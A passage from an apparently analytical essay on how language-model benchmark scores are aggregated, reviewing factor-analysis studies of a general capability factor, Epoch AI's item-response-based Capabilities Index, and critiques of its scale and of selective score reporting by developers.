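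"Revealing the structure of language model capabilities" concluded that these capabilities are "not monolithic" and identified three factors. However, the average correlation of 0.56 between tasks means that the first principal component must account for more than half of the variance in the scores. The scores can therefore be accurately described as having both three factors and one dominant component.

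The three factors also fitted the data poorly. Their Tucker-Lewis index, a standard measure of fit, was 0.61, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, grouped the tasks almost identically, which Burnell and colleagues found reassuring. But it used the same 29 models, a few of which strongly influenced the results. Two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while the next model scored 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. The smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 on the language modelling factor and alone accounts for over half of the variance in those scores.

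Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (−0.50). The negative correlation is plausible because the training moves a model away from imitating ordinary text. A median over all 27 tasks would hide these opposite changes, which counts against relying on a single number. The later factor studies probably found fewer factors partly because they did not test next-word prediction.

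### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) used far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They built 12 tests from existing benchmarks, covering mathematics, commonsense reasoning, reading and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in tests of human abilities.

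Ilić and Gignac planned a model with four abilities (reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge) under one general factor, but it failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model scored only 0.814 on the Tucker-Lewis index. A two-factor model scored 0.870, but one of its loadings was 1.07, a sign of an unstable solution. They note that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

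What worked was a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a narrower one:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \gamma_j f_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $f$ is a shared factor for reading and knowledge, and $\gamma_j$ is zero for the mathematics tests. Ilić and Gignac also let three pairs of very similar tests share variance beyond these factors, such as the European and US history tests, which correlated at 0.97. The index rose to 0.977. In this model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and its loadings ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, the highest being for a test of algebra and statistics.

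This is good evidence of a strong common pattern, but weaker evidence for the exact structure. Ilić and Gignac adopted the bifactor model after three others had failed on the same data, so it needs testing on a fresh set of models. The sample also looks like a mixture of weak and strong models. Scores on the US history test were more polarised than an even spread over the whole range, which suggests that one group of models was close to guessing and another could do the test. As in the example with averages of 30 and 80, such a split raises every correlation.

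### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability", a neutral term, rather than general intelligence. They leaned towards the view that it reflects achievement, meaning knowledge and skill a system has already acquired. Gignac had earlier helped to define artificial intelligence as a system's capacity to complete novel tasks, and nobody can be sure how novel a benchmark question is to a language model that has learned from an immense amount of text.

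Ilić and Gignac give the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued at the time that this did not show intelligence, because IBM had designed Watson for that quiz and it would probably have done badly on reasoning tasks. He proposed testing computers on new IQ tests written by experts. None of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study was of this kind. They also had no tests of spatial ability and no good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and they left open whether their results showed intelligence.

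The median proposal has the same difficulty. A model trained on nearly every school and university subject will have a high median over exam-like benchmarks. This breadth is real and useful, but it may not carry over to problems unlike anything in the training data.

### Newer models

The common pattern persisted as models improved. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, also from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 59% for Humanity's Last Exam and 89% for GPQA Diamond.

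Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The overall result correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Psychologists regard Raven's matrices as a classic measure of reasoning about new problems. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this isn't strong evidence of a separate ability. Still, the 75% describes ten particular benchmarks, and a test less similar to them might not fit the pattern.

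Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, assembled a much wider table of 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in only 23.3% of the cells. They predicted scores they had hidden most accurately when they used two factors. In the parts of the table without gaps, two factors explained over 90% of the variance. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a typical error of about 4 points.

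Zeng and Papailiopoulos's two-factor result is closer to Zhu's one-factor result than it sounds. In Zhu's table, the first component explained 79% of the variance and the second about 8%, together about 87%. Zhu asked whether a second component stood out from noise, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked whether adding one improved predictions.

The last column below makes the results of five studies more comparable. For the first three, the figures come from the formula for the first component and the studies' average correlations or loadings.

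| Study | Models | Tests | Published result | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31%, 17% | At least 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 65.6%, plus a narrower factor | At least 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% | About 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component | 90% |

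### Whether the common pattern is weakening

Krakauer asked how the pattern has changed over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, though more than half of the scores are missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported keeping only that one.

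Later models tend to be better at everything, which raises all the correlations. Krakauer therefore subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, but all ten correlations were still positive. Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date in a three-factor analysis, and the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

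Krakauer then divided the models into periods and analysed each one separately, using four of the five benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to this rise and fall. The paper's explanation is that developers at first followed the same recipe of ever larger models and more data, so every ability improved together. They then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

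The explanation may be right, but the groups are too small to establish the trend. After standardisation, three models can differ in only two independent ways, so two components must account for all the variance. Even if four tests were unrelated, the first component would average about 72% of the variance for three models and around 60% for four. The published figures for those periods are 79% and 64%, not far from these chance averages. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for the last period and calls that period's result descriptive.

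Krakauer also points to a second eigenvalue of 1.88 in the last period as a hint of a new dimension. That value cannot be right, because the four eigenvalues add up to 4 and the first is 2.56. It appears to be too large by a factor of 4/3 because the calculation mixes two definitions of variance, so the correct value would be about 1.4. With so few models, even random scores would often produce a second eigenvalue above 1.

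The two middle periods are better evidence. Parallel analysis finds a common factor in both, and on the full set of five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%. But finding a factor in both periods does not test whether it became weaker. Correlations from so few models are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.90 across eight models has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 across seven has one from about −0.05 to 0.96. An average over several pairs of benchmarks is steadier than a single correlation, but every pair uses the same few models.

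A real fall could also come from a narrower range of ability among the models, which lowers correlations even if the abilities are related exactly as before. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between these two periods, so there were fewer weak models and less room for scores to rise on the older benchmarks. Zhu's 79% from July 2026 gives no sign that the fall has continued, although that table mixes models of many ages and strengths, which would help to keep the figure high.

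### Trade-offs that arithmetic produces

Krakauer also removed the first component from the 19 models' scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation masked by the general pattern, where improving one ability weakens another.

The method itself produces most of that negative average. When the weights are nearly equal, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. The remainders for each model then add up to roughly zero, so positive ones must be offset by negative ones. With two benchmarks, one remainder is exactly the opposite of the other. With $K$ benchmarks of similar variability, the average correlation must be about $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.25 for five.

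The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Scores on harder reasoning problems seem to correlate with each other, as do scores on more routine calculation and coding. This pattern would fit a small second factor, but it doesn't show that getting better at one group makes a model worse at the other.

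### The general factor and a plain average

In these tables, the general factor is almost the same number as an average score. Krakauer's first component gave the five benchmarks weights between 0.44 and 0.46, and equal weights would all be 0.447. As new models joined the table, the weights changed most when DeepSeek V3 was added, rotating by 6.4 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, so the old and new weights would produce nearly identical scores, although Krakauer treats the change as an important shift in what general intelligence means for AI.

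The loadings in factor analysis vary more, so it is worth checking how much the variation matters. If the one-factor equation holds, the correlation between $g$ and a plain average of the standardised scores is

$$\frac{\sum \lambda_j}{\sqrt{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum \left(1 - \lambda_j^2\right)}}$$

For the ten loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues published, the correlation between the average score and the general factor is $8.64/\sqrt{74.7 + 2.5} \approx 0.984$. The best possible weights would raise it only to 0.987, and a median of the standardised scores would also reach about 0.98. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, the tests also share a narrower factor. Their published loadings and correlations imply about 0.93 for the average, while the reliability they report implies 0.97.

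Across a wide range of models, then, the choice of rule for combining scores makes little difference, provided the scores are standardised. This supports the median proposal, but only modestly, because almost any sensible rule would do as well. A median of raw percentages still has the problems with difficulty described earlier.

How the scores are combined matters much more among the leading models. In the example with ten loadings, the specific parts of the scores add an error to the plain average equal to about 18% of the standard deviation of $g$ over all the models. That error is negligible when the models range from very weak to excellent. But if a group of leading models varies only a fifth as much in $g$ as the whole table, while the specific parts vary as much as before, the correlation between the average and $g$ within that group is about 0.74. If the group varies only a tenth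 as much, the correlation is 0.48. Rules that weight the specific parts differently will then rank the models differently. For example, in the 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mean and median but behind it by harmonic mean.

Standardising also brings back a problem from voting theory, because each benchmark's standard deviation depends on which other models are in the table. If one leading model beats another by 10 points on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 5, its lead is worth 2 standardised units. If someone then adds many weak models and the standard deviation rises to 25, the same lead is worth only 0.4. On another benchmark, where the weak models do about as well as everyone else, leads keep their value. The two leaders can therefore swap places even though neither one's scores have changed, as can also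 happen with mean win rate.

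## Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Median scores are a fair way to compare two models only if both were tested on the same benchmarks, and often they weren't. In data that Epoch AI published in 2025, Llama 2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, scores 70% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. GPT-5 scores 87% on the competition problems of OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, whose much harder problems were written by mathematicians. The median of GPT-5's two scores is 56%, so Llama 2-70B would rank higher only because its test was easier.

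Testing both models on all three benchmarks would settle this case. Doing the same for every model and benchmark would be expensive, because evaluators would have to run each new test on every old model, including some that developers have withdrawn, and keep running the old tests on new models that get almost everything right. In practice the list of tests keeps changing, so a median of 60 on the tests of 2021 means something very different from a median of 60 on those of 2026.

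### Capability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place test-takers and test questions on one scale. It comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took exams of different difficulty. The ECI applies the idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

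$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

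The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
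| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Turning the formula around gives the capability that a score $p$ implies:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and at 20% they are 1 to 4, so the distance between those scores is $2\ln 4/\alpha_b$, or about $2.77/\alpha_b$. Dividing 2.77 by the two slopes gives the 35 and 13 points in the table. So a rise from 40% to 60% is a much bigger advance on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, although the two rises would count the same in a median.

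This closely resembles the earlier equation with offsets and loadings. If we replace each score with the logarithm of its odds, the slope acts as the loading and $-\alpha_b D_b$ as the offset. The important difference is that the analyst estimates the loading and offset for each benchmark, whereas the median works well only if they are similar across benchmarks.

### One model's capability by hand

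The difficulties and slopes below come from rough curves fitted to the scores that Epoch AI published in 2025. The model and its three scores are invented.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Score | Implied capability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 0.13 | 96% | 134.4 | 3% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 137.5 | 0.27 | 60% | 139.0 | 89% |
| FrontierMath | 157 | 0.16 | 6% | 139.8 | 7% |

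For GSM8K, the odds are 96 to 4, or 24 to 1. The logarithm of 24 is 3.18, and dividing by the slope gives 24.4 points, so the implied capability is 110 + 24.4 = 134.4.

A plain average of the three estimates would rely too much on GSM8K. If the model had scored 98% there instead of 96%, its implied capability would have been 5.5 points higher, whereas two extra percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME would add only 0.3. A few lucky answers near the top of a curve can therefore change the estimate a lot. If the benchmarks are otherwise equally noisy, the best weights are approximately proportional to $\alpha_b^2\,p(1-p)$, which is largest for steep benchmarks and for scores near 50%. These weights give the model an estimated capability of 138.9.

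The median score is 60%, which in this example comes from the most informative benchmark. If the model takes two more tests exactly like GSM8K and scores 96% on both, its median rises to 96%, but its estimated capability moves only from 138.9 to 138.6. If the two extra tests instead resemble FrontierMath and the model scores 6% on each, its median falls to 6% and its estimated capability is 139.0. Easy and hard tests that provide little information about the model have little effect on its estimated capability.

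The method doesn't protect against duplicate benchmarks in the informative range. Epoch AI points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. This happens because the index uses only each benchmark's overall score, whereas standard IRT uses the answer to every question. Epoch uses overall scores because many benchmarks don't publish individual answers.

### How the index is fitted

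So far the difficulties and slopes were given, but Epoch has to estimate them together with the capabilities. It can do this because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. With the slopes above, its capability is 17.8 points above the difficulty of GSM8K and 9.6 points below that of OTIS Mock AIME, so the two benchmarks are about 27 points apart. Models tested on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath connect those two benchmarks in the same way. Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 can then be placed on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

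The current version uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all the unknown values together. It starts with a range of possible values for each unknown, then uses the scores to determine which combinations are more plausible. Epoch AI sets wide, flat starting ranges for capability and difficulty, and uses no information about a model's release date, developer or training. For each model, it publishes the average of the plausible capability values and an interval containing the middle 90% of them.

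The fit also allows for noise in the scores. Each benchmark has its own noise level, $\sigma_b$, and the standard deviation of a score around its expected value $\mu$ is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The noise is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Scores in the middle are still more informative about capability, because the curve is steep enough there to make up for the extra noise.

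Epoch AI then converts the results to its published scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for every other model describes its position relative to them. Anthropic fits its own version mostly to internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing, to receive an ECI. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, however extreme. The rule excludes models whose tests were nearly all too easy or too hard, because such scores give little more than a lower or upper limit on capability. A very strong new model may therefore have no ECI until evaluators find hard enough tests for it.

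The scores' uncertainty intervals can be wide compared with the gaps between leading models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so another model that scored 157 could easily be no better.

These intervals are also probably too narrow as estimates of general ability, because the formula gives each model a single capability value and treats all other deviations as independent noise. If a model is unusually good at coding and is tested on ten coding benchmarks, the fit counts its scores as ten separate pieces of evidence for high capability.

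### Scores that developers leave out

The fit also treats scores as missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model did. That assumption is doubtful when developers choose which results to announce, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may pick the flattering ones.

Suppose a developer runs eight equally informative benchmarks, and the capabilities they imply vary around the model's true capability with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer publishes only the best four scores, the estimate will be about 2.9 points too high on average. The 90% interval does not account for this error. The median of the four published scores would be too high for the same reason.

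To reduce the problem, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. In the example, adding four such scores from other benchmarks would halve the error to about 1.5 points.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows how much the public data still depend on developers. In a table of 4,605 scores, 23.3% came from Epoch's own tests, 33.9% from independent leaderboards and 26.0% from the models' developers. The source of the other 16.8% was unclear. On the ten benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones, developers supplied 40% of the scores. Selective reporting could therefore distort the distance between generations as well as the ranks of particular models.

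If every developer selected results to the same degree, the errors would partly cancel when models are compared, but developers may differ. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. That would make these models look closer to proprietary ones than they are.

### Tests of the method

Epoch AI developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind and tested it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Their original fit, which was simpler than the current one, chose values that minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

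A single capability number for each model reproduced most scores fairly well. The average $R^2$ was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the benchmark's average. Both figures measure how well the curves match the data used to fit them, which is easier than predicting new results.

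The errors also followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than expected. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models beat their expected scores and several Claude models fell short. Epoch took this as weak evidence that developers had optimised for different skills. That interpretation fits the small "Claudiness" component in its data.

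A more demanding test compared capability with a measurement from outside the table. METR, a research group, times how long people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each AI model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85.

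Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. So the combined scale seems to contain useful information that most single benchmarks lack. However, capability and time horizons both rose steeply from one generation of models to the next, which inflates the correlation. The test is therefore much weaker evidence about differences between models from the same year. Epoch also didn't compare the combined scale with a mean or median of the same scores.

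The researchers then used the scale to study progress. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To separate better methods from larger training runs, they assumed

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is the amount of computation used in training and $b$ represents the quality of the methods. In three families of Llama models, each built with one recipe, $k$ averaged 0.168. Among leading models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore reach a given capability with $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ times less computation each year. The estimate is very rough: depending on the Llama family, the plausible range ran from no improvement to fifty-fold.

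They also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected that the pace had doubled within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so Epoch recommends it only as a prompt for further investigation. In the real data, the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold.

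The estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks may also be unreliable. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and Epoch thinks this made some benchmarks look harder than they are.

### What one point means

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Expected scores stay the same if 100 is added to every capability and difficulty, because the formula uses only the differences between them. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch originally fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, or 46% more. On the current scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, or 15% more, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

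Differences between scores look more meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the formula, equal rises in score multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever its starting point. With the slopes above, ten extra points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Treating equal multiples of the odds as equal gains in ability requires a large further assumption.

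Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that we have no good reason to take that step. The distances on the scale come from the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same S shape, only shifted or stretched. Other shapes can fit about as well. In Epoch's own comparison, which Lewis cites, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% had an $R^2$ of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-shaped curve.

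The distances between models depend on the shape of the curve that relates capability to benchmark score. On the S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are three equal steps in capability. On a straight line, the steps are 23, 15 and 7, so the first is about three times as large as the last. The benchmark scores alone give little basis for choosing between the two shapes. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

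Even a perfect scale of success on test questions would not show how much better one model is than another at the underlying ability. Lewis compares the problem with football, where running speed has a proper unit but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at the game. Similarly, someone who answers six mathematics questions out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but not 50% better.

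Time horizons do have a natural unit, minutes, but treating minutes as a direct measure of capability leads to an odd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the gain of 426 minutes would exceed all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5. The same gain is only 1.3 doublings. When Epoch introduced its index, one doubling corresponded to about 5 ECI points, so a linear rise in ECI and an exponential rise in time horizons can describe the same progress.

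Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, similarly argues that most benchmarks are collections of tasks with no natural unit, and that their makers may have packed many tasks into a narrow band of difficulty. A model that improves slightly within that band will then seem to improve a lot. Lizka doubts that combining benchmarks fixes this, because people build them for similar reasons and with similar blind spots. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent observations.

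These objections matter most for claims about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A scale that compressed the higher values could make this growth look steady without changing any model's rank.

Lewis also suggests that new benchmarks could have produced the bend. Around 2024, developers released models that reason at length before answering, and evaluators introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so the index may have come to represent more of the skills at which those models excelled. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the steeper slopes could equally be a real change that the formula handled correctly.

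Other evidence is mixed. Progress on time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks sped up at about the same time, but progress on WeirdML did not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* concludes that several measures clearly accelerated, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### What survives a change of scale

The strongest defence of the index is that many of its uses don't require its points to measure equal amounts of ability. Any transformation of the scale that preserves order keeps the ranking the same, so the index can still identify the stronger of two models. Expected benchmark scores also stay the same, provided the curves change to match the new scale, which lets people use the index to predict how a model would do on a test it hasn't taken.

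Lewis accepts much of this. ECI scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97, so replacing the scores with ranks gives very similar results. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on the broad order and spread of the models, though it can affect the measured size of a particular advance.

*The Price of Intelligence* is an unusually direct test of the difference between ranks and distances. Zhu wanted to know how fast the price of AI of a given quality had fallen, which required a measure of quality for models with very different sets of test results. Using a formula much like Epoch's, Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks.

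Zhu placed the ten linking benchmarks on the scale, then placed everything else relative to them. Each linking benchmark had scores for models from before and after July 2024 and could still separate recent models. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs. All the weakly correlated pairs consisted of GSM8K and an older knowledge test, which suggests that the benchmarks measure partly different things.

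The resulting order agreed well with other rankings. Its rank correlation was 0.93 with the ECI (across 504 models) and 0.70 with LMArena's ranking by human preference (across 69). As Zhu notes, almost any competent measure would pass such checks, and the ECI draws on much of the same data. For a harder check, Zhu used individual questions from five benchmarks to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then compared those estimates with the model's overall capability. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

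Zhu then tested whether the linking benchmarks behaved differently for older and newer models of equal estimated capability. Six of the nine benchmarks the test could assess did. Leaked questions could be the cause, since newer models have had more chance to train on them, but other differences between model generations could produce the same result.

Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the order of the models. The capability estimates with and without them had a rank correlation of 0.998. But the estimated fall in prices changed a great deal, because it depends on how far apart the models are on the capability scale.

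| How the analysis treats errors in capability | Annual price fall, all ten linking benchmarks | Annual price fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 59% | 32% |
| Corrects for them statistically | 53% | 30% |
| Draws many plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% |

The first two changes are statistically clear. The change in the last row, Zhu's planned analysis, could be due to chance. Even so, two scales can put models in almost the same order but differ greatly in how far apart they place them. A high rank correlation between two indices, or between an index and a median, is therefore weak evidence for any claim about the speed of progress.

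### When one axis isn't enough

In every index with a single capability, the expected score on each benchmark rises with capability, so a more capable test-taker should do better than a less capable one on every benchmark. Noise can explain small exceptions but not systematic ones.

This rule fails badly for comparisons between people and AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, while many models do poorly on them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, even skilled people from outside the field score about 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best models score above 94%. One capability score for people and one for models can't account for both people's lead on the puzzles and the models' lead on the science questions.

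A 2026 extension of the index gives each test-taker four abilities. It also includes nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lambda_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's level on ability $k$, and $\lambda_{bk}$ is how much that ability helps on benchmark $b$. $d_b$ is the threshold the weighted abilities must exceed, $c_b$ is the score expected from guessing, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before. A puzzle benchmark can depend mainly on one ability and a science exam on another, so people can score higher than AI models on one benchmark and lower on the other.

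The formula still lets a strong ability make up for a weak one on the same benchmark. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge on an answer. It is still unclear how often strengths actually compensate for weaknesses within a benchmark.

They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on each most purely:

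- Fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, from science exams and FrontierMath.
- Agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as software projects.
- Legacy question answering, from older and mostly saturated tests.

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than the single-ability version did, but the data alone did not determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the table was filled in, about six scores per test-taker, and repeated calculations produced different sets of abilities. To get a consistent set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability. They also assumed that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, although the data could outweigh this assumption.

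In late August 2026, the leading models were above every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning. This is partly because the tests reward recall across a whole field, and human specialists do surprisingly badly on such tests. The models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic capabilities. They had probably passed average people, but not experts, on fluid intelligence.

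Even these comparisons are uncertain, because four of the ten calculations placed the human levels differently, and in those four the leading models were below the average person on fluid intelligence. People seemed to be ahead on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had run the latest models on the tests that best define that ability.

A single scale works much better for comparing language models with one another than with people, because the models learn from similar text, find similar tasks easy and fail in similar ways. When people are included, the overall ranking depends heavily on the mix of tests. A median over mostly science exams would put a leading model above nearly everyone, while a median over mostly abstract puzzles could put the same model below the experts.

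## What produces the common factor

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. This makes a single combined score useful, but whether it measures general intelligence depends on why the scores are correlated. The correlations don't show the cause, because several different causes would produce much the same scores.

| Explanation | Why a model that does well on one test does well on others |
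|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Every test draws on it |
| Overlapping component skills | Any two tests draw on some of the same smaller skills |
| Mutual reinforcement | Getting better at one skill makes others easier to learn |
| Model size | Larger models learn more of everything |
| Shared training data | The same text and practice questions prepare a model for many tests |
| Broad investment | Developers with more money and staff work on every skill at once |

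Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, a larger network could have more of one underlying ability or more of many separate ones. They differ mainly in what should happen when someone intervenes on a model. If a developer trains a model only on coding and its law scores rise too, the two skills must be connected somehow. If only its coding scores rise, either the skills are separate or the training taught a narrow trick.

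### A general factor without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can match the predictions of Spearman's theory even if no general ability exists. In the invented example below, six skills are uncorrelated across models. Each test requires three of them, and no skill is needed for more than two tests.

| Skill | Law | Coding | Science | Image puzzles |
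|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying rules exactly | yes | yes | | |
| Reading dense text | yes | | yes | |
| Spotting exceptions | yes | | | yes |
| Calculating | | yes | yes | |
| Keeping track of many items | | yes | | yes |
| Reading diagrams | | | yes | yes |

Suppose every skill has a variance of 1 and a test score is the sum of its three skills. Each score then has a variance of 3. Any two tests share exactly one skill, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/3. All six correlations are equal, so a one-factor model with a loading of $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ on every test fits them perfectly, and an analyst who saw only the scores would report a general factor.

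The average score would still be a good summary in this case. Each skill counts towards two tests, so the average reflects all six skills equally. But a developer could not raise every score by improving a single ability. Training a model to read diagrams would improve its results in science and image puzzles but not in law or coding.

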